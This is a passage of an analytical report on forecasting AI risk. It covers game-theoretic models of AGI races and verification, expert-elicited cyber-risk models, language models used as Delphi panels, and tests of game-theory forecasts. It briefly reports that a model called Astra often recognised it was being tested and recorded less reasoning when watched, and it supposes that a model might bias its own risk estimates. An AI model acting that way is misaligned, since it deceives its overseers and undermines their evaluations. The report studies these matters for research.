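Once the agreement is running, the threat of an open race becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI gets closer, as it could in Abraham and colleagues' model. In Sytsma and Moon's model, states can cheat in secret, so deterrence also depends on the chance of detection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each quarter of mutual restraint is worth 1 more to each state than a quarter of open racing, and that a secret breach is worth 3 because it improves the cheat's chances of reaching AGI first. Inspectors notice half of all breaches, and the other state then races until AGI arrives. If both states expect AGI in three years, a breach loses the cheat an average of 0.5 × 12 = 6, twice what it gains. With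 six quarters left, the average loss equals the gain, and with four quarters left, the loss is only 2, so cheating is worthwhile.

Better inspection delays the breakdown but can't prevent it. Even if inspectors notice every breach, a state gains by cheating when fewer than three quarters remain. A state that wrongly believes AGI is near has the same reason to cheat. The gain from a breach would probably grow as AGI approached, which would bring the breakdown forward.

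A state that expects to suffer from the catastrophe it makes more likely has a further reason to comply. If a breach adds a danger that lowers the cheating state's payoff by 2, the net gain from cheating is only 1, and inspectors who notice half of all breaches can deter it until two quarters before AGI. But Sytsma and Moon point out that some breaches are purely about getting ahead. Fear of catastrophe doesn't prevent those, so the agreement depends on detection.

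Sytsma and Moon recommend penalties that would still apply after AGI arrives. If a state caught cheating stood to lose something worth 6 afterwards, such as a share in the benefits, the average loss of 3 would match the gain from cheating even in the last quarter. But a state that won by cheating might be too powerful to punish. They advise creating the penalties early, while the threat of a renewed race can still reinforce them.

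Gan gives another reason why an agreement may weaken with time, even if AGI comes no closer. During a pause, capability stands still but the number of chips keeps growing, and Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a country that secretly resumes development reaches the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Deterring a breach takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the outset. If both sides also do verified safety research during the pause, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

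All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario for a US-China agreement by the AI Futures Project. Gan takes several inputs from that scenario. An agreement that also limited the number of chips would lengthen these periods, but it would also delay ordinary uses of AI.

The models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Sytsma and Moon differ mainly in whether the race has a finish line. Without one, the threat of a future race has the same weight every year, so a constant lag either always allows pacing or never does. With one, the same inspectors can be good enough one year but not the next. The model without a finish line suits someone who expects AI to keep improving without a decisive moment, and the other suits someone who expects the first AGI to settle the contest.

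### Why information helps in some models and hurts in others

Openness between rivals helps in both models, but in the 2013 race model, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. The table compares the results.

| Model | What rivals learn | Can they respond? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 | How strong each team is | No | More risk than if nobody knows |
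| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How strong each state is | No | Less risk than if each knows only its own strength, unless small leads decide the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How far the other firm has got | Yes, after a lag | Pacing becomes easier |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the other firm has stopped | Yes, after a lag | Mixed, depending on trust |
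| Sytsma and Moon | Whether the other state complies | Yes, until AGI arrives | Restraint becomes possible, but less so near the end |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether rivals can react. In the 2013 model, a team that learns a rival is close behind has no later move in which to reward restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, information is useful only because a firm can respond to a breach. In the earlier example, two firms that could never see each other's progress would pace only if the hazard were at least 10%, instead of 4%.

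The models also differ in what competitors learn about each other. Teams in the 2013 model learn how strong their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh's firms all have the same top speed, so they learn only about each other's conduct. A real disclosure usually reveals both. If an evaluator publishes test results for an unreleased AI model, competitors can see whether its developer has kept to the agreed pace and how close they are to overtaking that developer.

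Which effect is larger probably depends on how much time is left before AGI. Early in a long contest, competitors can still respond to what they learn. Close to AGI, Sytsma and Moon's repeated game becomes more like a single decision, and the 2013 warning about evenly matched teams becomes more relevant. The conflict is smaller if evaluators report only whether a company has broken the agreement and keep its capabilities confidential, as is also true of the openness that Askell and colleagues recommend. Those reports would supply most of the information required for the trigger strategy, though governments that distrust the evaluators would ask to see more.

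In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing a dangerous technology can't start again. The danger comes from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, racing forever is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by stopping while the other continues. If they do race forever, disaster is certain.

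Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a type that will never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster, and when it is high, they almost always stop. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, and faster detection can make things worse. If news is slow, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped means a long period of danger, so a firm may prefer to stop immediately. Somewhat faster news shortens that period, and each firm then wants the other to go first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is very fast. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, although no one knows where real companies are on this scale.

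*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes work by Stafford and Trager on agreements modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which a leader shares some of its technology and a rival leaves the race in return. They found that the leader has an incentive to make this exchange if the rival isn't too close. Such a deal would suit a leading country with a distant follower better than two American companies with similar models.

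### What experts and measurement would have to supply

Under Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, the question is whether the hazard is larger than the growth that pacing gives up. Companies can estimate α and β from their own sales, but the hazard is much harder to estimate. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency and has followed the evidence closely, but the figure is a judgement and doesn't specify a time period. Spread over ten years, a 50% chance is a hazard of about 7% a year, at which either racing or pacing can last in the example. Over five years it is about 14% a year, at which only pacing lasts.

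Other estimates are even further apart. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of full-speed development, which is an average hazard of 92% a year, and a lower case of 25%, which is 19% a year. The 272-expert Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6%, or about 3.6% a year, just below the lower cutoff. But AI companies could survive some of the outcomes the panel counted as catastrophes, while the disaster in the model ends their profits permanently.

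Rivals may keep racing even when the hazard is high. If two racing firms' profits doubled every year, α − β would be about 0.69, and with *g* at 0.6 they would gain from pacing only at hazards above 28%. In Gan's lower case, they would therefore keep racing. An elicitation limited to questions about danger would miss this, because the firms' choice depends equally on how much money they expect to make.

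The speed of safety progress, *g*, may vary, though Fudenberg and Koh treat it as constant and independent of what the firms do. Amodei argues that researchers can learn a lot about alignment from today's models, while those of 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to have helped much. If he is right, safety research speeds up as capability grows, and a slowdown helps more at some stages than at others. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. This figure, too, is fitted to an AI Futures Project judgement, that strict safety rules would reduce the 75% risk to 40%.

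It is also becoming harder to tell where the threshold is. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers could not say whether it was safe. The trigger strategy assumes both firms agree on the safe pace. If they disagree, a company may believe it is keeping to that pace while its rival thinks it is cheating, and this could start the race that the threat was meant to prevent.

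Detection is the most promising quantity to measure. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, that an agreement could require operators to hand over usage records, and that specialised chips could confirm how they had been used without revealing the details. Engineers can test such methods, but they can't decide how many missed violations are acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, and neither number came from a seismologist. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

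The article also warns that better verification can be self-defeating, because better analysis of monitoring data reveals more secrets as well as more violations. It adds that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no reason to accept monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include the harm a rival suffers from being observed, while Sytsma and Moon recommend technology that reduces it.

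Evaluators inside a company could measure the lag between building a model and deploying it by recording both dates, so the lag needs no forecast. Fist and colleagues say that AI capabilities double about every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity, so a six-month lag would hide roughly one doubling.

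## Models assembled from expert judgement: MTAIR and cyber-risk models

Experts play a small role in the game models, such as estimating the yearly hazard of a disaster or the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. In another family of models, experts decide which events lead to which and how likely each step is, and a computer calculates the overall risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the nuclear industry. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them.

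### How disputes became a diagram

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project mapped the debate about whether advanced AI will lead to catastrophe. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the debate's "cruxes", the disagreements on which the others depend. The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts, and drew each hypothesis as a node and each influence as an arrow. The map covers the analogies behind people's first beliefs about AI, the routes to human-level machines, the speed of progress, whether training could produce systems with their own goals, the effects of safety research, and the ways people might lose control of AI.

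Such a diagram can show what people disagree about, as in this example with invented numbers. Two researchers agree that safety methods have a 60% chance of failing if AI capabilities jump suddenly and a 20% chance if they grow gradually. One thinks a jump is 70% likely and the other 10%, so the first puts the chance of failure at 48% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) and the second at 24%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely a jump is, though they may think they disagree about safety methods. A third researcher who thinks the speed of progress makes no difference to safety would disagree about the diagram's arrows, and changing the probabilities wouldn't settle that dispute.

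The team described a standard procedure for fields where nobody disputes the structure. Experts check the diagram and give each node a probability distribution, and the modellers might average their answers. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from the distributions many times and recording how often each outcome occurs.

The team thought the field of AI wasn't ready for this because experts disagree about what its basic terms mean, so they started with a card-sorting exercise adapted from anthropology and sociology. An expert groups cards bearing terms from AI safety, adds any missing terms, and explains the grouping to an interviewer. The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts, which would lower confidence in everything else the model produced.

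The project completed the map and a first version of the software, which accepts probabilities. When the team described its elicitation plans, it had tried the card sort only internally, and the quantitative stage was still mostly a plan. The team thought the map might be more valuable than the numbers. MTAIR shows that experts' disagreements can be laid out in a common structure, but it provides little evidence about whether running probabilities through that structure would produce good estimates.

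### Canaries

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) also propose that experts draw diagrams, in their case to find early warning signs of AI developments that could transform society. They call these signs canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

In the first step, experts list milestones on the way to the development in question. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use daily, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone. In the second step, the experts draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would make progress on the second possible, and vote if they can't agree. In the third, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks that block everything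 beyond them.

To anticipate election manipulation, for example, researchers could ask people who run online influence campaigns what limits them. They might answer that voters stop replying when they notice they are talking to a bot. Language specialists would then map the skills a convincing bot needs, and regulators could monitor the skill that enables the most others.

Cremer and Whittlestone also applied the method to human-level AI, using interviews in which 25 experts from several disciplines named the main limits of current machine learning. They identified three candidate canaries: flexible memory, representing inputs as separate and reusable concepts, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as intentions. But they drew the graph's arrows themselves, so they didn't test the central part of the method, in which a group of experts argues over the graph. They acknowledge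 that only trials can show how accurate the method is.

The method assumes that capabilities arrive in some order, with enough time between them for governments to act. Large language models have since acquired many skills at once from general training, which makes that assumption less reliable. Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers which problems to solve first.

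### Splitting a cyber attack into steps

Regulators now have a practical reason to want quantitative risk estimates, because the code of practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term. Cyber attacks are among the best-developed areas of this modelling. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the method.

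Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. The yearly harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, so the yearly harm is $25 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by a fifth, the harm roughly doubles.

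The researchers estimated the chance of success by splitting the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. An attacker has to complete every step, so the model multiplies the probabilities. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. If AI raises each step to 85%, it succeeds 20% of the time. Where an attacker can try two techniques and needs only one to work, chances of 50% and 40% combine to 70%.

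Dividing an attack into finer steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows defenders where the attack is most likely to fail. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that finer steps also force experts to picture one route and ignore others that an overall judgement would have allowed for. The researchers therefore use broader steps for attacks by states, whose methods are often unknown.

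The cyber-risk models start from a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers estimated this baseline from incident data and had an expert review each model. To test whether the review worked, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test involved only one reviewer.

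The researchers then linked AI capabilities to each factor using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each selected task, experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve and estimated the chance that attackers using that system would complete the step. Their answers give a curve relating benchmark performance to risk, so the researchers can estimate the risk from a new AI system without consulting the experts again.

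The benchmarks limit how accurate the curve can be. AI systems don't all solve the tasks in the same order, so the hardest task a system can solve is only an approximate measure of its ability. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system can trick people, which is most of what a phishing attack involves.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Even this scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of the model's ten factors at each of five capability levels. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts answered, discussed their answers in an online workshop and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model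 answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

### Multiplying averaged answers

The researchers then had to combine the experts' answers, and the obvious method can give badly wrong results. Suppose two experts disagree about which step of a two-step attack is hard.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
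| Expert 1 | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Expert 2 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Averaged answers | 55% | 55% | 30% |

Both experts think the attack succeeds 18% of the time, but a model that averages their answers at each step and then multiplies the averages gives 30%. The averages describe an attack with two moderately difficult steps, which neither expert believes in. The procedure MTAIR described for better-understood fields averages answers at each node, so it would have this problem.

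Multiplying averaged answers can also produce an underestimate. If one expert gives both steps a 90% chance and another gives both a 20% chance, their results for the whole attack are 81% and 4%, which average 42.5%. Multiplying the averaged answers still gives 30%.

Murray and colleagues avoid this by using one expert's answers for the entire chain in each run. The computer picks the expert at random and repeats the process many times. In the table's example, every run gives 18%. In the second example, half the runs give 81% and half give 4%. The average, 42.5%, matches no expert's view, which is Morgan's objection to combining experts at all, so the full spread is more informative.

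*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also describes taking a simple average of the five simulated experts' answers to each question. Multiplying those averages would bring the problem back, though the error is small when the experts answer similarly.

A single expert's uncertainty can cause the same error. Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that AI helps a lot with both steps, making the chance of completing each 90%, or helps little with either, making it 20%. The chance of completing both steps is then 42.5%, but if the expert reports the average of 55% for each step, the model gives 30%.

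To prevent this, Murray and colleagues ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Success at the first step makes it more likely that AI helps a lot, so the expert should answer 77% for the second, and 55% times 77% gives the right result. The method relies on experts making this adjustment in their heads. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

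### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected yearly damage above the baseline. A hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. In some scenarios, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly raised their success rate or the damage they caused.

The largest increase from the 2025 systems was in amateur phishing. The simulated experts reasoned that AI can already write personalised emails and collect information about targets. This reasoning is plausible but has little basis in the two benchmarks, which don't measure those skills.

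AI appeared to reduce the risk in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought the tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the reduction also came from how the language model estimated ranges. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of a very high value, and the model replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones. For example, if an attack usually causes $1 million in damage but has a 10% chance of causing $20 million, the average is $2.9 million. An estimator who gives the same best guess but leaves out the rare case lowers the average to $1 million, which makes AI seem to have reduced the harm.

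The nine human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about probabilities, and the gap grew as the AI system became more capable. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. A few very high estimates pulled the average total risk above the middle half of the results.

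Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Small differences multiply along the chain, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's. The other eight results may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider comparisons between risks more useful.

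### Language models as the expert panel

Landolt and colleagues used language models instead of an expert panel in their release model. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested more thoroughly whether language models can replace expert panels. Their panel consists of five copies of one model, each with a different role, such as malware analyst or former intelligence officer. The copies go through Delphi rounds, with another copy as mediator.

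Nobody knows the true chance that a given gang will succeed with AI's help, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on quantities that can be checked. They took published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, removed one, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from using the average of the other agents' results. The correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98.

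When Lorenz and Fritz hid the agents' names, the correlation mostly vanished. The panel was evidently relying on prior knowledge of how strong the various AI models were. That takes skill, but placing one model among its known competitors is much easier than estimating how often criminals get past defenders in practice.

The second test compared the language models' estimates with those of human experts. In a March 2025 study by the group behind the nine scenarios, two human panels estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from AI, compared with 25% without it. The two panels' answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points away from the same panel. Because the human panels differed so much, agreement with experts is a rather loose standard.

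Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study and found that both language models put the ransom payment below the baseline. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 if it does. The models' written reasoning showed that their estimates were low because most of the simulated panellists started from the product of these figures, $165,000. With a clearer question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Human panels can misread a question too, but reconvening one would take weeks.

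Language models are less reliable at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Changing the role a model played made little difference to its answers. Two roles played by the same model differed on average by 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 afterwards, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. Five roles in one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts, and a panel of several different models would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

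Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since language models would be helping to judge the danger of systems like themselves. A more capable model might recognise what its estimates are for and bias them. Policymakers may trust a model's estimates less than those of human experts, even if they are equally accurate.

### False precision

A common objection to all these models is that they make guesses look like measurements. Cremer and Whittlestone see little advantage in numbers for very broad questions, where they might convey a false sense of certainty. Jackson and colleagues report that participants at a workshop of 22 experts had the same worry about detailed models built on little data. In the ten-step attack, an expert whose estimates are five percentage points too high at every step would put the overall chance of success at 20% instead of 11%, an error as large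 as the whole effect of AI in the example.

The usual reply is that someone who calls an attack "likely" and wants money for defences has also judged its probability, but in a form nobody can examine. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and recorded losses stay flat, the modellers know they have to revise it. Murray and colleagues publish their figures partly so that other experts can say exactly which ones they dispute.

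The reply's conclusion is right, but some of its steps are not. Someone who says "likely" has perhaps committed to something between 60% and 90%, but has no opinion on the ten conditional probabilities the model requires. Events are also a weaker check on mistakes than the reply suggests. Jackson and colleagues note that sources differ widely on the damage from cyber attacks and that vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI played a part. Data like these would probably reveal a tenfold error but not a 50% one. For catastrophes that haven't happened yet, there are no outcomes to check against.

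How much precision a model needs depends on its purpose. Two models' estimates of yearly damage can differ severalfold even when both show that one defence would prevent more damage than another. Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement on rankings a good sign in itself. Legal thresholds, however, require absolute estimates. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by whether an event could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a model would have to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause such an event. Models that cover only selected scenarios are likely to underestimate that probability.

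### Reactions that the models leave out

Most of these models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. Their model also does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and AI raises their success rate from 5% to 10%. A model that assumes attackers and defenders don't change their behaviour predicts that successful attacks will double from 50 to 100. If the better odds attract another 500 attempts, the number of successful attacks will rise to 150, and if defenders then push the success rate down to 6%, the number will fall to 90.

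Some of the researchers who reported on the workshop had earlier proposed a model that includes defences. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events with arrows pointing to it. The arrows can't form a loop, so the diagram can show attackers responding to a defence but not the defenders' next response. The number of probabilities also grows quickly. A yes-or-no event that depends on ten others requires 1,024, one for each combination of their outcomes. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding time steps, using agent-based models or updating simple models often. The first two require still more numbers, and all three require people and money that the field lacks.

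AI developers react as well. A company that learns its new system would double the damage from ransomware might delay the release, strengthen its safeguards, or release the system anyway because a competitor is about to launch a similar one. The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, so the company's decision doesn't appear in them.

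## Forecasting tests of game theorists, role-players and experts

No one can yet check a forecast about an AI slowdown against the outcome, but researchers have tested game theorists, role-players and experts on older disputes. Such tests are rare. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, emailed 474 addresses of game theorists to ask for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts. He received 18 replies, some of them automatic, and none contained such evidence (Green 2002, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*).

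### Green's experiments on real conflicts

Green's test used six real conflicts, most of them disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Everyone received the same description of a conflict and the same short list of possible decisions, one of which matched the actual decision.

Role-players, mostly students, each received a part before reading about the conflict. For a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The two sides bargained, and if they hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

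Green emailed 558 people to recruit game theorists, and 21 took part. They had a median of about six years' experience, worked alone and spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each forecast. A third set of participants, again mostly students, read the description and picked the most likely decision. The role-playing groups were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and these unaided judges 28%. Random choice would have been right 27% of the time.

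Some commentators suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts that resembled ones game theorists had tried to forecast. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for these three and for five of the original six.

| Conflict | Random choice | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
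|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and owners split revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers decide on new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
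| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players forecast more accurately than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. The role-players' most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. More experienced game theorists did no better than newer ones.

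These results surprised people. Green asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others with an interest in conflicts what they expected, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival generators before a change in the market. The executives ignored the outcome because it was so far from what they believed, but it turned out to be right.

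### Criticisms of the comparison

The most serious objection is that Green may not have tested game theory. He found no evidence that the game theorists built formal models. Five economics students read the game theorists' explanations from the 2002 study and rated how far each had applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of the theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but with 97 forecasts that difference could easily be due to chance.

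Green replies that the participants knew what he was testing and that he would publish their names, so if they didn't use their tools, they presumably thought them unhelpful or too laborious. That is a fair point about game theorists asked for a quick opinion, but it has little bearing on models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, whose authors work out the consequences of their assumptions in detail.

The results also depend on which conflicts are counted. In the sixth conflict of the 2002 study, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its drugs. The game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School (not the Armstrong of the 2013 race model) excluded this case because the board wasn't dealing with another party. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) shows that the exclusion lowers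 the game theorists' average to 28%, the same as random choice. The reason for the exclusion is sound, but Armstrong applied it after seeing the results.

Oddly, game theorists did best in the one case without an opponent. Green cites an explanation from the economist Herbert Gintis, who argues that people behave like self-interested calculators in anonymous markets but quite differently when they face each other. If he is right, models that assume governments are self-interested calculators may be least reliable in direct negotiations between them.

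Scott Armstrong thinks the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists, because they had volunteered and had a reputation to protect, while many of the students were in a class. But he was Green's collaborator and had supplied the descriptions of four of the first six conflicts. He recognised the problem and called for a replication by someone who believes in game theory.

Two other objections appear in *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a summary of a commentary by George Wright. Gary Bolton argued that designing a good role-play already requires knowledge of game theory. Wright thought game theory could forecast general market behaviour and laboratory games but was of limited use for one-off conflicts. An AGI race would be a one-off conflict, so Wright's defence of game theorists gives little support to using game theory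 to model one. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that the commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion.

For most of the conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of options after the event, so the right answer was always among the options Green's participants saw. Forecasters of AI governance would also lack this advantage, because experts who draw up a list in advance can leave out what actually happens, as the 2017 workshop on malicious use left out deepfakes of private individuals.

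The dispute between Iraq and Syria was the only one of the eight between governments. It was also where the game theorists came closest to matching the role-players' accuracy, with six of eight forecasts right compared with nine of ten role-plays. With so few forecasts, the difference may be due to chance. It is also unclear how well students could play the leaders of the United States and China, who would be negotiating over a technology that may change during the talks.

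Conflict experts who relied on their own judgement forecast no better than game theorists. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reports that about a third of their forecasts were right, and that the share rose to 45% when experts worked systematically from similar past conflicts. For an AI slowdown, the obvious analogies are arms control agreements, though an expert would have to judge how closely each resembles an agreement about AI.

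Wright and Fergus Bolger had earlier reviewed 20 studies of expert judgement. Experts did well in six, on subjects such as weather and horse-racing odds, and poorly in nine, while the other five had mixed results. Bolger and Wright concluded that experts judge well when a question falls within their professional experience and the task allows them to learn, as when a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Specialists in AI governance have had few treaties to learn from.

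### Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, makes much larger claims for game theory. He is not Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who wrote the AGI race model with Dziuda and Polborn. For each actor, experts estimate the outcome it wants, its power to influence the decision, and how much it cares. The experts don't have to forecast the result, because his model uses their estimates to calculate which actors would put pressure on which others, who would give way, and where the bargaining would end.

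The simplest rule of this kind leaves out the bargaining and weights each actor's position by the actor's power times its interest. As an invented example, suppose three governments are negotiating a limit on AI training, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete halt).

| Government | Position | Power | Interest | Power × interest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 75% | 45 | 0.45 |
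| B | 50 | 30 | 100% | 30 | 0.30 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 25% | 25 | 0.25 |

C is the most powerful government but has the least weight because it hardly cares. The weighted mean is

0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 40.

The weighted median is the position at which the running total of the weights, counting up from position 0, passes one half. The total is 0.45 at position 0 and 0.75 at position 50, so the median is 50.

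The mean represents a compromise that every government pulls towards its own position, while the median represents the result of a contest won by the side with more total weight. In such a contest, a limit of 50 would beat no limit, because B and C together weigh 0.55, and it would beat a halt, because A and B together weigh 0.75.

Small errors by the experts can change the median a lot. If they put government A's interest at 100% instead of 75%, its weight rises to 0.52. The mean then moves from 40 to about 35, but the median drops from 50, a substantial treaty, to 0, no treaty.

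*The New Nostradamus*, a forum post that quotes a profile of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, credits him with more than 2,000 predictions. It also quotes Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who said the agency tested Bueno de Mesquita's model on scores of issues before the events happened and found it accurate 90% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agency's own analysts were right about the same issues and how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate. If most of the issues were questions with obvious answers, such as whether a government would stay in power for another six months, 90% would be unremarkable.

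Lists of successes are even weaker evidence. In Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game*, the host introduced Bruce Bueno de Mesquita by mentioning his predictions about Brezhnev's successor, the Good Friday Agreement and the Persian Gulf War. If 90% of 2,000 predictions were accurate, about 200 were wrong, and the host mentioned none of those.

Outsiders have also had trouble checking how the model works. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, found no clear account of it in the open literature and had to piece one together from his many publications. All three worked for Australia's defence research organisation, so they were potential users rather than rivals.

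Even if the 90% accuracy figure is correct, it doesn't show that the game theory is responsible, because people who can say accurately what each actor wants, and how badly, already know most of what they need to make a good forecast. To find out what the model adds, one would have to compare its forecasts with a simple average of the same expert estimates.

### Decisions in the European Union

Robert Thomson and colleagues organised such a comparison in *The European Union Decides* (2006). Its data cover 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals. The researchers interviewed experts on each proposal and placed the member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100. They also recorded how much each actor cared about the issue and what the EU eventually decided.

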